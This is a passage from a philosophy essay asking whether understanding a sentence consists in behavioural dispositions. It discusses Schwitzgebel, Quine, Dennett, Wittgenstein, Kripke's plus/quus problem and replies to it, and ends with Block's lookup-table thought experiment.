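Schwitzgebel answers this for belief with the idea of a stereotype, a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs, though a white or three-legged tiger is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions. The one for being hot-tempered includes getting angry at small provocations, cooling down slowly after a fight and becoming frustrated quickly. To be hot-tempered is just to match this stereotype well enough, and he thinks the same is true of believing something.

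His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. He doubts that anyone could finish the list of associated dispositions without circularity, but people don't need the whole list. Anyone can say something about how a person would be disposed to act if she believed that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, even though perhaps nobody had ever considered believing it. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. The more of the associated dispositions a person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that she has the belief.

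Schwitzgebel sorts the dispositions into three kinds. He writes about belief, but the table extends his scheme to understanding. The examples in its last column don't require the driver to believe the dispatcher.

| Kind of disposition | Believing that there is beer in the fridge | Understanding "The north bridge is closed until Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Going to the fridge if she wants a beer | Pointing to the right bridge on a map if someone asks which one he meant |
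| Phenomenal, meaning to do with conscious experience | Feeling surprised if the beer is gone | Finding it odd if he adds that he drove over it an hour ago |
| Cognitive, meaning to do with other changes of mind | Concluding that there is beer in the house | Working out that, if he is right, Thursday's wedding party will need another route |

Some of these dispositions are not dispositions to behave, so the account isn't behaviourist in the strict sense. It also doesn't try to replace mental terms. Like Owens's account, it can freely mention the driver's other beliefs and desires, so it avoids the Chisholm–Geach objection.

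A person can also fail to do what the stereotype leads us to expect and still have the belief. Joe may be too stingy to offer his guest a beer, or a gunman may have told him to keep quiet. Schwitzgebel says such conditions excuse the failure. One general test he considers is whether the failure stays contained. When the gunman leaves, Joe will talk about the beer again, and he was probably thinking about it all along. But if he sincerely denies having any beer, and nothing explains the denial, we should expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel thinks the test adds little because it restates what people already mean by "other things being equal", and he relies on practised judgement instead.

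Extending the account to understanding removes one of these excuses. Joe can believe there is beer in his fridge and still not agree when someone says so in English, because he may not know English. But not knowing English doesn't excuse a listener when the question is whether she understands an English sentence.

The account also allows for partial understanding. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She will give the right date in a quiz, but she won't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620. He uses her as an example of someone between believing and not believing, and she is at least as good an example of half understanding a sentence. On his view, once we have described all of a person's dispositions, it is a mistake to ask what she really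 believes underneath. Someone who identifies understanding with dispositions should say the same about asking whether the child really understands.

### What public use can settle

Michael Dummett offered another reason to think that understanding is nothing more than these dispositions. In *The Philosophical Basis of Intuitionistic Logic* (1975), he argued that whatever belongs to the meaning of a sentence must be able to show itself in how people use it. Otherwise, two speakers could agree on every use of a sentence and still mean different things by it, and neither could ever find out. A child learns a language from what other people say and do, so she might learn everything they could teach her and still miss the meaning.

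If Dummett is right, two listeners who are ready to use a sentence in exactly the same ways can't differ in how they understand it. Each part of what a listener understands must be able to show in some use of the sentence, but nobody has to be able to list those uses in advance. A critic can reply that an undetectable difference in meaning is unlikely rather than impossible. People accept that others feel pain much as they do without being able to rule out every alternative, and they might treat meaning the same way.

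Dummett used his demand to argue against the idea that understanding a sentence always means knowing what would make it true. Nobody can check the sentence "An even number of geese flew over this river on a certain day five thousand years ago," so it is hard to see how the driver could show that she knows what would make it true. One reply is that she shows it by counting geese today and by using "even" and "five thousand years ago" correctly in other sentences. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough.

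Quine held the more austere view that there is nothing to meaning beyond people's dispositions to respond to what they can all observe. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist meeting people whose language nobody has translated, who say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But first he has to translate "is the same as", and someone who prefers "rabbit part" can take that phrase to mean "belongs with". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. He thought that no further fact makes one of them correct, a thesis called the indeterminacy of translation.

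In the same way, the driver would turn south whether she took "bridge" to mean a bridge or an undetached part of one. If her understanding consists only in such dispositions, no fact settles which she means. John Searle replied in 1987 that this refutes the premise that understanding consists only in dispositions, because each of us knows that by "rabbit" we mean rabbits and not rabbit parts. But adding the driver's silent thoughts to her dispositions may not settle what she means, since she thinks in words and someone could raise Quine's question about those words too.

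Anyone who identifies understanding with dispositions must therefore either accept some indeterminacy or find more in the dispositions than Quine did. Accepting it has few practical consequences in this example, because the rival translations yield the same predictions about everything the driver would say or do at the river.

### What makes the dispositions one state

Suppose someone invents a single name for the driver's dispositions to sneeze in dusty rooms, hum on motorways and say "no" about Thursday. She has all three, but they don't make up a state of mind. A defender of the dispositional view has to explain why her readiness to find another route and her readiness to translate the sentence belong together when these three don't. The explanation should also show why a response nobody has thought of yet would belong with those two.

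Associating the dispositions in a stereotype is not enough to make them belong together, because people can be wrong to group things. Physicians once put a great variety of symptoms under the name "hysteria", and later physicians gave up the grouping. Still, the stereotype account fits the way children learn words from examples, and it explains why borderline cases exist.

Schwitzgebel defends his groupings as useful. Talking about beliefs helps us predict people because those who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have many of the others. The driver who sends a colleague south, for example, can probably also say which bridge is shut. Schwitzgebel dismisses the further question of what belief really is, comparing it to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, independently of the game.

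Usefulness is a good reason to keep a concept, but how useful a concept is depends on the people we apply it to. In a town where most people had only half the dispositions that go with understanding a sentence, in no regular combination, the word "understand" would be a poor guide to what people would do. But a visitor who had all the dispositions would still understand the sentence, so her understanding can't consist in the word's usefulness there. Usefulness also doesn't explain why the dispositions usually go together.

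Dennett's answer is that the dispositions form a rational pattern. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He argues that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in great variety. He imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the stockbroker orders shares. They have missed a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he adds that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than item by item, even if the shorter description gets some details wrong.

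This fits the driver well, since her responses have in common only that they make sense for someone who has taken in what the dispatcher said. That also explains why a new response belongs to the set. If she suggests a ferry for the wedding party, her suggestion belongs because it makes sense in this way, whether or not a stereotype mentions ferries.

In *What you know when you know how someone behaves*, Stout argues that only rationality could unify the commonplaces about what people do. There are infinitely many of them, but rationality reduces them to the single commonplace that people act as their beliefs and desires make it rational to act. He doesn't think anyone can fully specify rationality, though, because people can describe a situation in indefinitely many ways, and a new description may reveal a new reason to act. For example, a driver who starts to think of a closed bridge as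 a quiet place to eat lunch has found a reason to go there.

Stout also shows how one attitude can stand out from such a pattern. He denies that there is a single way of behaving for each belief, just as there is no single shirt for the colour pink. For example, someone might take an umbrella when she goes out if it is going to rain, and leave it at home if it isn't. If we hold fixed that it is going to rain, we get a narrower way of behaving, in which she always takes an umbrella when she goes out. A person who behaves in this narrower way is taking it for granted that it will rain, so we can say that she believes it.

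This can be extended from belief to understanding. The driver knows how to get about with the bridge open and with it closed, but so does a driver who knows no English. The dispatcher's sentence can move only the English-speaking driver from one way of behaving to the other. It does so if she trusts him, and even if she doesn't, she knows which of the two he is trying to bring about. This specification is circular, because "trusts" is a mental term, but it does describe how the dispositions are connected.

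On the rational-pattern view, understanding consists in what a person does and would do, and requires no particular machinery inside her. Its proponents give up only the hope of describing the pattern in non-mental terms. More than one interpretation may also fit equally well, which Dennett, like Quine, accepted.

Of the four answers, only the appeal to a common cause abandons the behavioural view. A single infection can produce both a rash and a fever, and a single inner state might likewise produce all of the driver's responses. Quine had some sympathy with this approach. He thought of solubility as a physical trait that people first pick out by its effects and chemists later explain, and he hoped that physiology would one day explain verbal dispositions. A common cause would explain why the dispositions go together. But if understanding is that cause, the dispositions are only its effects,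 and a listener who had all of them because of a thousand unconnected mechanisms wouldn't understand. This is close to what Block says about a machine that looks up stored replies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Ryle's argument against searching for hidden causes of this kind. We often know that a wire conducts electricity or that somebody knows French without having discovered any hidden process, and discovering one would only entitle us to make the predictions we already make. If our ordinary inferences need hidden "rails" to run on, then so does the inference to the rails, and this starts another regress.

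This shows that people can recognise a disposition without knowing its cause, but not that it has no cause or that finding the cause would be pointless. Someone who knows why a wire conducts can predict what will happen when it gets very hot, even if she has never observed this. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett, who admires Ryle, calls it a point of "unexamined faith" that discoveries about the brain would shed little light on Ryle's questions.

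Someone who holds that understanding is a set of dispositions can accept that the dispositions have a common cause without identifying that cause with understanding. The structure of sugar explains why it dissolves, but salt has a different structure and is soluble too. Two drivers might likewise have the same dispositions because of different processes in their brains, and both would understand. The rational pattern in the dispositions would then make them one state. Each driver's brain would explain how she comes to fit that pattern.

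### Super-spartans and perfect actors

In *Brains and Behavior* (1963), Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. He then imagined people who have kept this up for so long that they no longer even admit to being in pain. They feel it and dislike it, but nothing they do shows it. If such people are possible, having a pain can't be the same as being disposed to show it. A perfect actor presents the opposite problem, since he can behave exactly like someone in agony and feel nothing.

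People can hide their understanding, as the super-spartan hides pain. The driver who pretends not to follow the dispatcher does this, and Stout mentions a spy who hides his knowledge of French and so does very badly at ordinary tasks in the language.

Schwitzgebel has two replies to cases of this kind. First, people who hide their state of mind have interests that excuse them from showing it, just as Joe's stinginess excuses him from offering a beer. Second, they still have the relevant dispositions to feel and to think, and if they didn't, there would be no reason to credit them with the state. Both replies apply to the spy. He wants to avoid discovery, and he follows the conversation at the next table and finds the jokes funny, though he keeps a straight face.

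Someone who wants to leave private feelings out of the account can use Block's notion of capacities, since the spy would answer in French if he wanted to be helpful. This handles both the spy and the super-spartans, but the condition now refers to a desire.

Falling back on capacities works less well for Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", whom Schwitzgebel also discusses. They have beliefs and desires about the weather but are built so that they can never act on them. To give them a capacity, one has to say what they would do if they had limbs or voices. But with enough additions almost anything would answer questions about rain, including a stone fitted with a working brain. The condition may therefore add only a means of expression and must leave the creature's inner organisation unchanged. This means that the appeal to capacities relies on facts about what is inside the creature, although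 it was meant to explain understanding only by what the creature could do.

Schwitzgebel can say that the weather watchers have beliefs because they feel surprise and draw conclusions. He then has to allow states of mind that nobody else could ever detect, and if their understanding could be hidden in the same way, Dummett's demand would fail. A defender of that demand has to say that the weather watchers don't understand anything, whatever they seem to feel or conclude. The choice between these positions makes little difference in the driver's case, because a person who finds the dispatcher's remark odd will usually ask the dispatcher what he means.

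## The view that understanding is an ability with standards of correctness

The driver may be disposed to get some things wrong. Suppose the dispatcher says that the north bridge is shut until Friday, meaning that it will open that day. The driver always takes "until Friday" to include Friday, so on Friday morning she tells a colleague that the bridge is still shut. A description of everything she is disposed to say would include this answer along with the correct ones, without marking it as a mistake. Philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein would rather call understanding an ability. A person who is able to add, or to use the word "until", is able to do it correctly, so there is a standard that her answers can fail to meet.

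### Knowing how to go on

In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein examines understanding by describing a pupil who is learning to write out series of numbers. In §143 the pupil may make random mistakes, or he may make a systematic one, such as writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 where the teacher wrote 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Wittgenstein sees no sharp line between the two kinds of mistake, though we are tempted to say that a pupil who makes the systematic one has misunderstood. He also holds that no one can say exactly how far the pupil has to continue correctly before he has mastered the series.

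In §151 one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and suddenly exclaims that he can go on. Perhaps he has thought of the formula n² + n − 1, which gives 1 when n is 1 and 29 when n is 5, or has noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or he may simply continue the series without thinking of anything. Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding, since the formula might occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. He says in §150 that "understands" is closely related to "can", and speaks of mastering a technique. In §199 he extends this to sentences, saying that to understand a sentence is to understand a language, and that to understand a language is to have mastered a technique. On this view, the driver couldn't understand the bridge sentence if she had no idea how to use "closed" or "until" anywhere else.

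Wittgenstein considers in §149 the objection that the ability must be a state of her brain. He replies that we would then need two ways of finding out whether she was in that state, one from what she does and another from how her brain is built. This leaves open whether some state of her brain gives her the ability, as does Ryle's point that we can know a wire conducts electricity without having found any hidden process.

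Hacker (2012) develops the same view in *Two Conceptions of Language*. He holds that understanding what somebody says consists in a cluster of abilities to explain it, respond to it cogently and act reasonably on it. He denies that understanding is a mental state, because it doesn't lapse when the listener is distracted or loses consciousness. That distinguishes it from a headache but not from a disposition, which also persists when nothing triggers it, as sugar stays soluble while dry. His view differs from the dispositional one in the role it gives to rules. He thinks that regular behaviour isn't enough for following a rule. The person must also be able to see the regularity and use it as a standard for telling correct performances from incorrect ones.

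### Behaviour as a criterion

If understanding is an ability, it doesn't relate to behaviour quite as a hidden cause relates to its effects. In *The Blue Book*, Wittgenstein distinguished criteria from symptoms using the example of angina, by which he meant a throat infection. If doctors call a disease angina when a certain bacillus causes it, then finding the bacillus is the criterion for angina. An inflamed throat is a symptom, because doctors have learned from experience that it accompanies the bacillus.

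Gordon Baker and Hacker, who wrote a commentary on the *Investigations*, argue that a criterion of understanding is weaker than a definition and closer to the concept than a symptom. A definition allows no exceptions, so if a vixen is a female fox, then every female fox is a vixen. Symptoms are discovered by observation. For example, a dispatcher might notice over the years that drivers who have understood him tend to reach for their keys. Criteria, by contrast, are part of what we teach children when we teach them the word "understand". Nobody discovered by experiment that people who understand "The north bridge is closed" tend to say "no" when asked if they can cross it. Criteria are also defeasible, meaning that further facts can cancel the support they give. If a friend was whispering the answers to a driver through an earpiece, her "no" no longer supports the claim that she understood.

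This explains why it is reasonable to credit the driver with understanding after a short conversation, even though nobody can list her dispositions. One needs to rule out an earpiece only if there is some reason to suspect one. The weakness is that an onlooker would hear the same words with or without an earpiece. He seems entitled to ignore the possibility because such arrangements are rare among drivers, which is an ordinary fact about drivers, not part of the meaning of "understand". The appeal to criteria is therefore better supported for people, whose ways of going wrong are familiar, than for a listener of a kind nobody has judged before.

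### Plus and quus

In §185 of the *Investigations*, a pupil who has learned to add 2 gets every number right up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. He has understood the order to add 2 as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000". Saul Kripke turned this case into a general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

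Suppose that every number the driver has ever added was smaller than 57. If she has in fact added larger ones, a higher number will do, because there is always some size she hasn't reached. Now she has 68 parcels in one van and 57 in another, and she works out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she means the same by "+" as she always has, she ought to say 5. He suggests that she has been using the sign for a different function, which Kripke calls "quus" and writes ⊕:

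x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The two functions agree on everything she has worked out so far.

| Question | Answer by plus | Answer by quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 25 and 31 | 56 | 56 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 68 + 57 = 125 | 5, because 68 is not less than 57 |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but asks whether it is the right answer given what a speaker means by "+". He trusts her memory and lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour and everything that has gone through her mind. He is therefore asking what makes it true that she meant plus, rather than what evidence she has for it. If she can't find such a fact even then, he concludes that there isn't one.

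She might reply that she learned a general method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps when one of them has 57 or more marbles. He can also reinterpret the words or signs of any further instruction she offers. Like Ryle's regress of rules for applying rules, this suggests looking at what she is ready to do rather than at what she tells herself.

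### Kripke's three objections to dispositions

On the dispositional account that Kripke considers, the driver means plus because she is disposed to answer "125" when someone asks her for 68 + 57, and to give the sum in every other case. If she meant quus, she would be disposed to say "5". This answers the original sceptic, since people are disposed to say "125".

Kripke's first objection is that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had read them. He defines another function, "skaddition", which gives the sum of any numbers small enough for her to be disposed to add, and 5 for all others. Her dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition, so they don't determine which function she means.

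The second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker, Smith, who regularly forgets to carry. For 19 + 19 she adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, adds 1 and 1, and answers 28. We want to say that she means addition by "+" but does it badly. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function that gives 28 for 19 and 19, and she is computing it correctly.

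Kripke's third objection is that if the driver means plus, she should answer "125" if she wants to keep to what she meant. Her dispositions settle at most what she would answer, which may be wrong if she is tired or the sum is too long for her. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to the dispositional account come down to this one.

How much the third objection adds to the others depends on what "should" means. Boghossian takes it in a modest sense, in which a word that means green applies correctly only to green things. Almost everyone accepts that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. Some philosophers also hold that a speaker is obliged to use her words correctly, but Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, among others, deny this. A dispositional theorist can meet the modest requirement if dispositions really do pick out plus, because it would then follow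 that "125" is correct and that "28" is the wrong answer to 19 + 19. The objections from finitude and error target the assumption that dispositions do this. So the third objection is decisive only for someone who accepts the stronger and more disputed claim about obligations.

### The machine that breaks down

A calculating machine might seem an easier case, since an engineer can take it apart. Kripke considered this case in a footnote and in lectures in 1984, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) sets out. His target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, as a step in a program is. On a version popular at the time, a person multiplies if her brain runs a program for multiplying.

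A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot multiply numbers of every length. It can add them if it receives the digits column by column, since it only has to remember whether to carry a 1, but multiplication takes more memory as the numbers get longer. An abstract program can allow for unlimited memory, but a physical machine that runs it will still make occasional errors and eventually wear out. Burgess uses "nultiplication" for a function that gives the product of two numbers below some limit N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No machine will ever work with numbers large enough for its outputs to distinguish nultiplication from multiplication.

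Kripke argues that nobody can tell from a machine's physical properties alone that it has broken down. This is his reply to the suggestion that the machine would give the product if it didn't break down. For example, an old mechanical calculator with a worn tooth might never carry from the third column to the fourth. It is faulty if it is meant to add, but if it is meant to compute sums without that carry, it works perfectly and replacing the tooth would make it malfunction. To call it faulty, we have to say which program it is supposed to be running.

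In practice, the engineers' intention to build an adding machine settles the matter. If the same object had fallen from the sky, there would be no such intention to appeal to. Kripke thinks the brain is in this position, unless a god designed it and told us what it was for. Some philosophers believe that natural selection gives organs purposes without a designer. But selection could hardly have favoured multiplication over nultiplication, since the two agree on every number our ancestors came across.

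Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that philosophers can keep the usual account of physical computation, because it escapes this criticism without becoming circular. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, sides with Kripke and extends the argument to physical computers in general. If a computer's users may stipulate what it computes, we need to know which users may do so, and Buechner leaves that question open.

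Inspecting the inside of the machine helps with the original version of quus. A device that works by comparing each number with 57 needs a part that makes the comparison, and an engineer can check for one. Inspection helps less with nultiplication, because the machine's physical limits take the place of such a part. It doesn't help at all with the worn tooth. The engineer can describe the tooth and its effects completely, but she can't tell from that description whether the wear is damage.

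### Idealised speakers

A dispositional theorist can appeal to how the driver would answer under ideal conditions, in which she never tired or died. Kripke replies that if these conditions involve physical changes, such as stuffing her skull with extra brain matter, nobody knows what she would say. She might go mad, or begin to answer by a rule like quus. The conditions could instead be that she has the means to carry out her intentions with respect to very large numbers. She would then certainly give the sum if she intends to add, but that intention is what the sceptic wants explained.

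Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on the star Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, the driver's dispositions with small numbers might extend to numbers she will never reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian answers that the glass would be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri as it is here, whereas the driver might need a brain the size of the universe to deal with such numbers. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion. Boghossian is right about a driver who has to take in the whole sum at once, but his answer has less force if she can do it a little at a time.

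David Lewis thought that one could rule out quus without idealising the speaker. Adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, whereas quadding requires a change at 57, which makes quus a less natural thing to mean. This is surely part of why nobody suspects the driver of quadding. But Boghossian doubts that the notion of naturalness that applies to properties like having a certain electric charge also applies to mathematical functions. The driver also doesn't work out what she means by comparing how natural the candidates are. Naturalness is good evidence that she means plus, but it is much less clear that she means plus because it is more natural.

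### Warren's single steps

Jared Warren's account of 2020 breaks addition down into small tasks, as some earlier accounts did. A driver who adds on paper works on one column at a time. For 68 + 57 she takes three steps:

1. 8 and 7 make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1.
2. 6 and 5 and the carried 1 make 12, so she writes 2 and carries 1.
3. Only the carried 1 is left, so she writes it down, and the answer is 125.

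At each step she sees two digits from 0 to 9 and may have a carried 1 to add. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and a person who can handle all of them can handle any column of any sum.

This largely answers the objection from finitude. The driver is in the same situation at the thousandth column as at the third, so she needs more paper and time but no new disposition or larger brain. She would still die before finishing the longest sums, so the sceptic can say that her rule is to stop carrying at some column she will never reach. But what triggers each step doesn't depend on how many columns came before, so following that rule would require a change in her, and there is no sign of one. Warren's approach is hard to apply to the bridge sentence, because nobody has found 200 small steps that would produce all the answers that make sense for someone who has understood it.

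The objection from error is harder to meet, and Warren agrees that the problem of finitude depends on it. He answers that someone who forgets to carry in the 17th step is adding but has made a slip, because in normal situations, where nothing interferes with her thinking, she is stably disposed to carry there. Her disposition must also be "general", meaning that she gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind.

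Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (*Synthese*), objects that other functions meet these conditions too. One is temporal quaddition, which requires quadding on every prime-numbered attempt (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and adding on the rest. Suppose that the driver answers "125" to the same question every time. She departs from temporal quaddition on each prime-numbered attempt, or 25 of the first 100, 168 of the first 1,000 (16.8 per cent) and under 8 per cent of the first million. The proportion keeps falling towards zero, which is all that Warren's stability condition requires, so by that test she is also stably disposed to give the answers of temporal quaddition.

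Warren could reply that addition fits her answers better, because she never departs from it. But real speakers make slips, and some odd function always fits their answers, slips included, better than addition does. If the theory requires the closest fit, every slip becomes part of the rule, but if it allows a looser fit, it also allows rules like temporal quaddition. Something other than fit has to decide between addition and these rivals, and Lewis's naturalness is one candidate.

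Berg also gives a case with an ordinary word. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches calls both "elms", even in good light and with a clear head. Her disposition is general and stable, so on Warren's account she means "elm or beech" and makes no mistake. Yet she agrees that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. A defender of Warren could reply that she is also disposed to let a botanist correct her. Berg answers that the standard then comes from the botanist, or from English speakers generally, rather than from her own dispositions. This seems right, and it counts against explaining meaning by one speaker's dispositions. It doesn't rule out an explanation that also includes other people's dispositions, although that explanation faces the difficulty that a whole community can share a mistake.

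Berg is less convincing about a speaker who mistakes cows for horses on a foggy night. Warren says that what she means there depends on what she would say in normal situations, and Berg thinks this makes the account circular, as an appeal to ideal conditions is. But a glass wrapped in padding is fragile because of what would happen to it without the padding, and that explanation isn't circular. The real difficulty, which Berg raises next, is Warren's admission that some errors may occur even in normal situations. An error is an answer that conflicts with what the speaker means, and if her dispositions in those situations settle what she means, it is hard to see how any of them could conflict with it.

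Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, avoids much of this by requiring less of speakers. He thinks they can mean plus without being disposed to give every sum, just as they can mean "prime" without recognising every prime number. They need only be disposed to accept something obvious. For "and", that would be inferring "the bridge is closed" from "the bridge is closed and the road is wet", if they consider the inference and have no reason against it. For addition, he tentatively suggests the step from "There are 68 letters and 57 boxes" and "No letter is a box" to "There are 68 + 57 things that are letters or boxes". Smith can take that step and still get the total wrong, so her 28 counts as a mistake. But Båve works the account out only for "and", and he freely uses notions such as inference and having a reason. He shows that many of the usual exceptions are easier to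 handle than they look, but he does not answer a sceptic who asks what makes it the case that Smith is thinking about addition.

### Meaning without further facts

Another reply is that the driver means plus by "+", and that no other kind of fact makes this so. Kripke admitted that this reply might be irrefutable but called it desperate. He found it mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that already settles the right answer for endlessly many sums, and how the driver could know she was in that state without inferring it.

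John McDowell thinks the mystery comes from the mistaken idea that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before it can fit or fail to fit anything outside it. That idea starts the regress of instructions in the marble example. Wittgenstein rejects it in §201 of the *Investigations*, where he argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people do when they follow the rule or go against it. Alexander Miller adds that people can apply a rule directly because they were trained in a practice of following such rules. The driver learned to add at school, so when she sees 68 + 57 she adds, without first deciding how to interpret the plus sign.

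This is a good reply to the demand for an inner instruction that explains itself. It also fits Hacker's view, since he thinks people's practice of following a rule connects it with the actions that accord with it. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out against Barry Stroud, one can ask the sceptic's question without mentioning instructions. The driver was trained on a finite number of examples, and one can still ask what made this training in plus. Miller answers that "training" and "practice" already involve meaning, and that philosophy can't explain them any further. That may be true. Some who hold the view, such as Claudine Verheggen, try to say more about what meaning requires, for example that a speaker must have dealt with another person and with things around them both. The reply allows the driver to mean plus, but it doesn't show how to tell from her answers that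 she does.

### Slips and different rules

A child writes three answers in her exercise book: 12 + 13 = 25, 19 + 19 = 28 and 16 + 17 = 23. She may be adding and forgetting to carry, or she may be correctly following a rule that has no carrying in it. Both descriptions predict these answers and any others she gives in the same way. Her teacher marks the last two wrong because the exercise was to add, and the lesson set that standard, not the child's answers.

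The teacher can find out more by giving the child two heaps of 19 marbles. If the child counts 38, looks at her answer of 28 and crosses it out, she treats 28 as a mistake by a standard of her own. This is close to Hacker's requirement that someone who has understood an explanation takes her later use of the word to accord with it. The crossing-out is good evidence, because a child who was following a rule without carrying would have no reason to cross anything out. A determined sceptic will nevertheless treat it as one more piece of behaviour that fits several rules.

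Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein a "sceptical solution" on which we should settle for judgements of this kind. We may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases, and if her wrong answers aren't bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be bizarre, whereas forgetting to carry is a familiar mistake. This accurately describes how people judge one another, and it explains why a shopper trusts a grocer to count out apples, but it is less satisfactory as an account of what meaning is. Boghossian and others object that if no facts settle what anyone means, then no facts settle whether anyone is following the community's rule either.

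The same choice arises when the driver says on Friday morning that the bridge is still closed. She may have misunderstood the dispatcher, she may have understood him but lost track of the day, or she may be right, if he meant to include Friday. Asking her what day it is would show whether she has lost track. To decide between the other two possibilities, someone has to find out what the dispatcher meant, or what English speakers usually mean by "until Friday". More answers from the driver about the bridge would not settle that, however many she gave.

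## Views that require something beyond the right responses

Suppose a listener would respond correctly, by the dispatcher's standard, to anything anyone might say about the bridge. On Ryle's view, that would settle whether it understood him. Ned Block disagrees, because he thinks understanding also depends on how the listener produces its responses. John Searle doubts that producing them would give the listener any grasp of what the words mean, and he later tied that grasp to consciousness. Donald Davidson thought that the listener's words must also be connected in the right way to things such as bridges.

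### Sensible answers to anything

Block improves the behaviourist's definition of conversational intelligence by replacing the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being brighter than somebody else. Under his definition, a system must be able to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". This is stricter than any actual test, because a judge might happen to ask only easy questions, and the system must also be able to reply sensibly to everything the judge could have said but didn't.

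This definition avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. People who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still have the capacity, and it is hard to see how anyone could have all of it just by wanting to seem intelligent. Block therefore needs a new kind of counterexample, in which something has the whole capacity but no intelligence.

### The machine that looks up its replies

His counterexample is a lookup table, a store that pairs every possible input with a prepared output and computes nothing else. It works like this:

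1. Fix a length for the conversation, say an hour. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so there are finitely many possible conversations.
2. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. They record these conversations on tape.
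4. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

In a smaller version, the programmers store just one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the judge's remarks alone then determine the next reply, so the machine needs to search only for those remarks. Such a machine might have these three entries for the bridge, with a slash between the judge's turns.

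| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| The north bridge is closed until Friday. | Right, I'll go round by the south one. |
| The north bridge is closed until Friday. / Can I cross on Thursday? | No, you'll have to wait. |
| The north bridge is closed until Friday. / I've got a permit for the barrier. / Can I cross on Thursday? | Yes, if the permit's still good. |

The machine handles the permit as well as the driver did, but she changes her answer because she knows what a permit is for, whereas the machine just looks up a different row. If the programmers had left out the third row, the machine could not have derived it from the other two. When the driver learns that a permit has run out, that one belief changes how she would answer a great many questions. The programmers have to enter each of those changes in the table separately.

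Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. But he thinks that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is her own although her parents did much to produce it.

The machine also differs from a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. The programmers finished their work before the conversation began and never hear the judge's questions, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine itself.

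Block's example doesn't depend on typing, so it also applies to a dispositional account of understanding that covers what people do as well as what they say. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such series of a given length, so programmers could in principle make a table that pairs each one with a movement. A robot using this table could turn the van south and look startled by the lorry on the closed bridge.

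### What the machine refutes

Block's machine is a counterexample to the claim that the capacity to respond sensibly is sufficient for intelligence. Its table would need more entries than the universe has particles, but the machine only has to be logically possible. Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one possible exception would refute it. He doesn't claim that sensible replies are poor evidence of intelligence in the actual world, where nobody has such a table.

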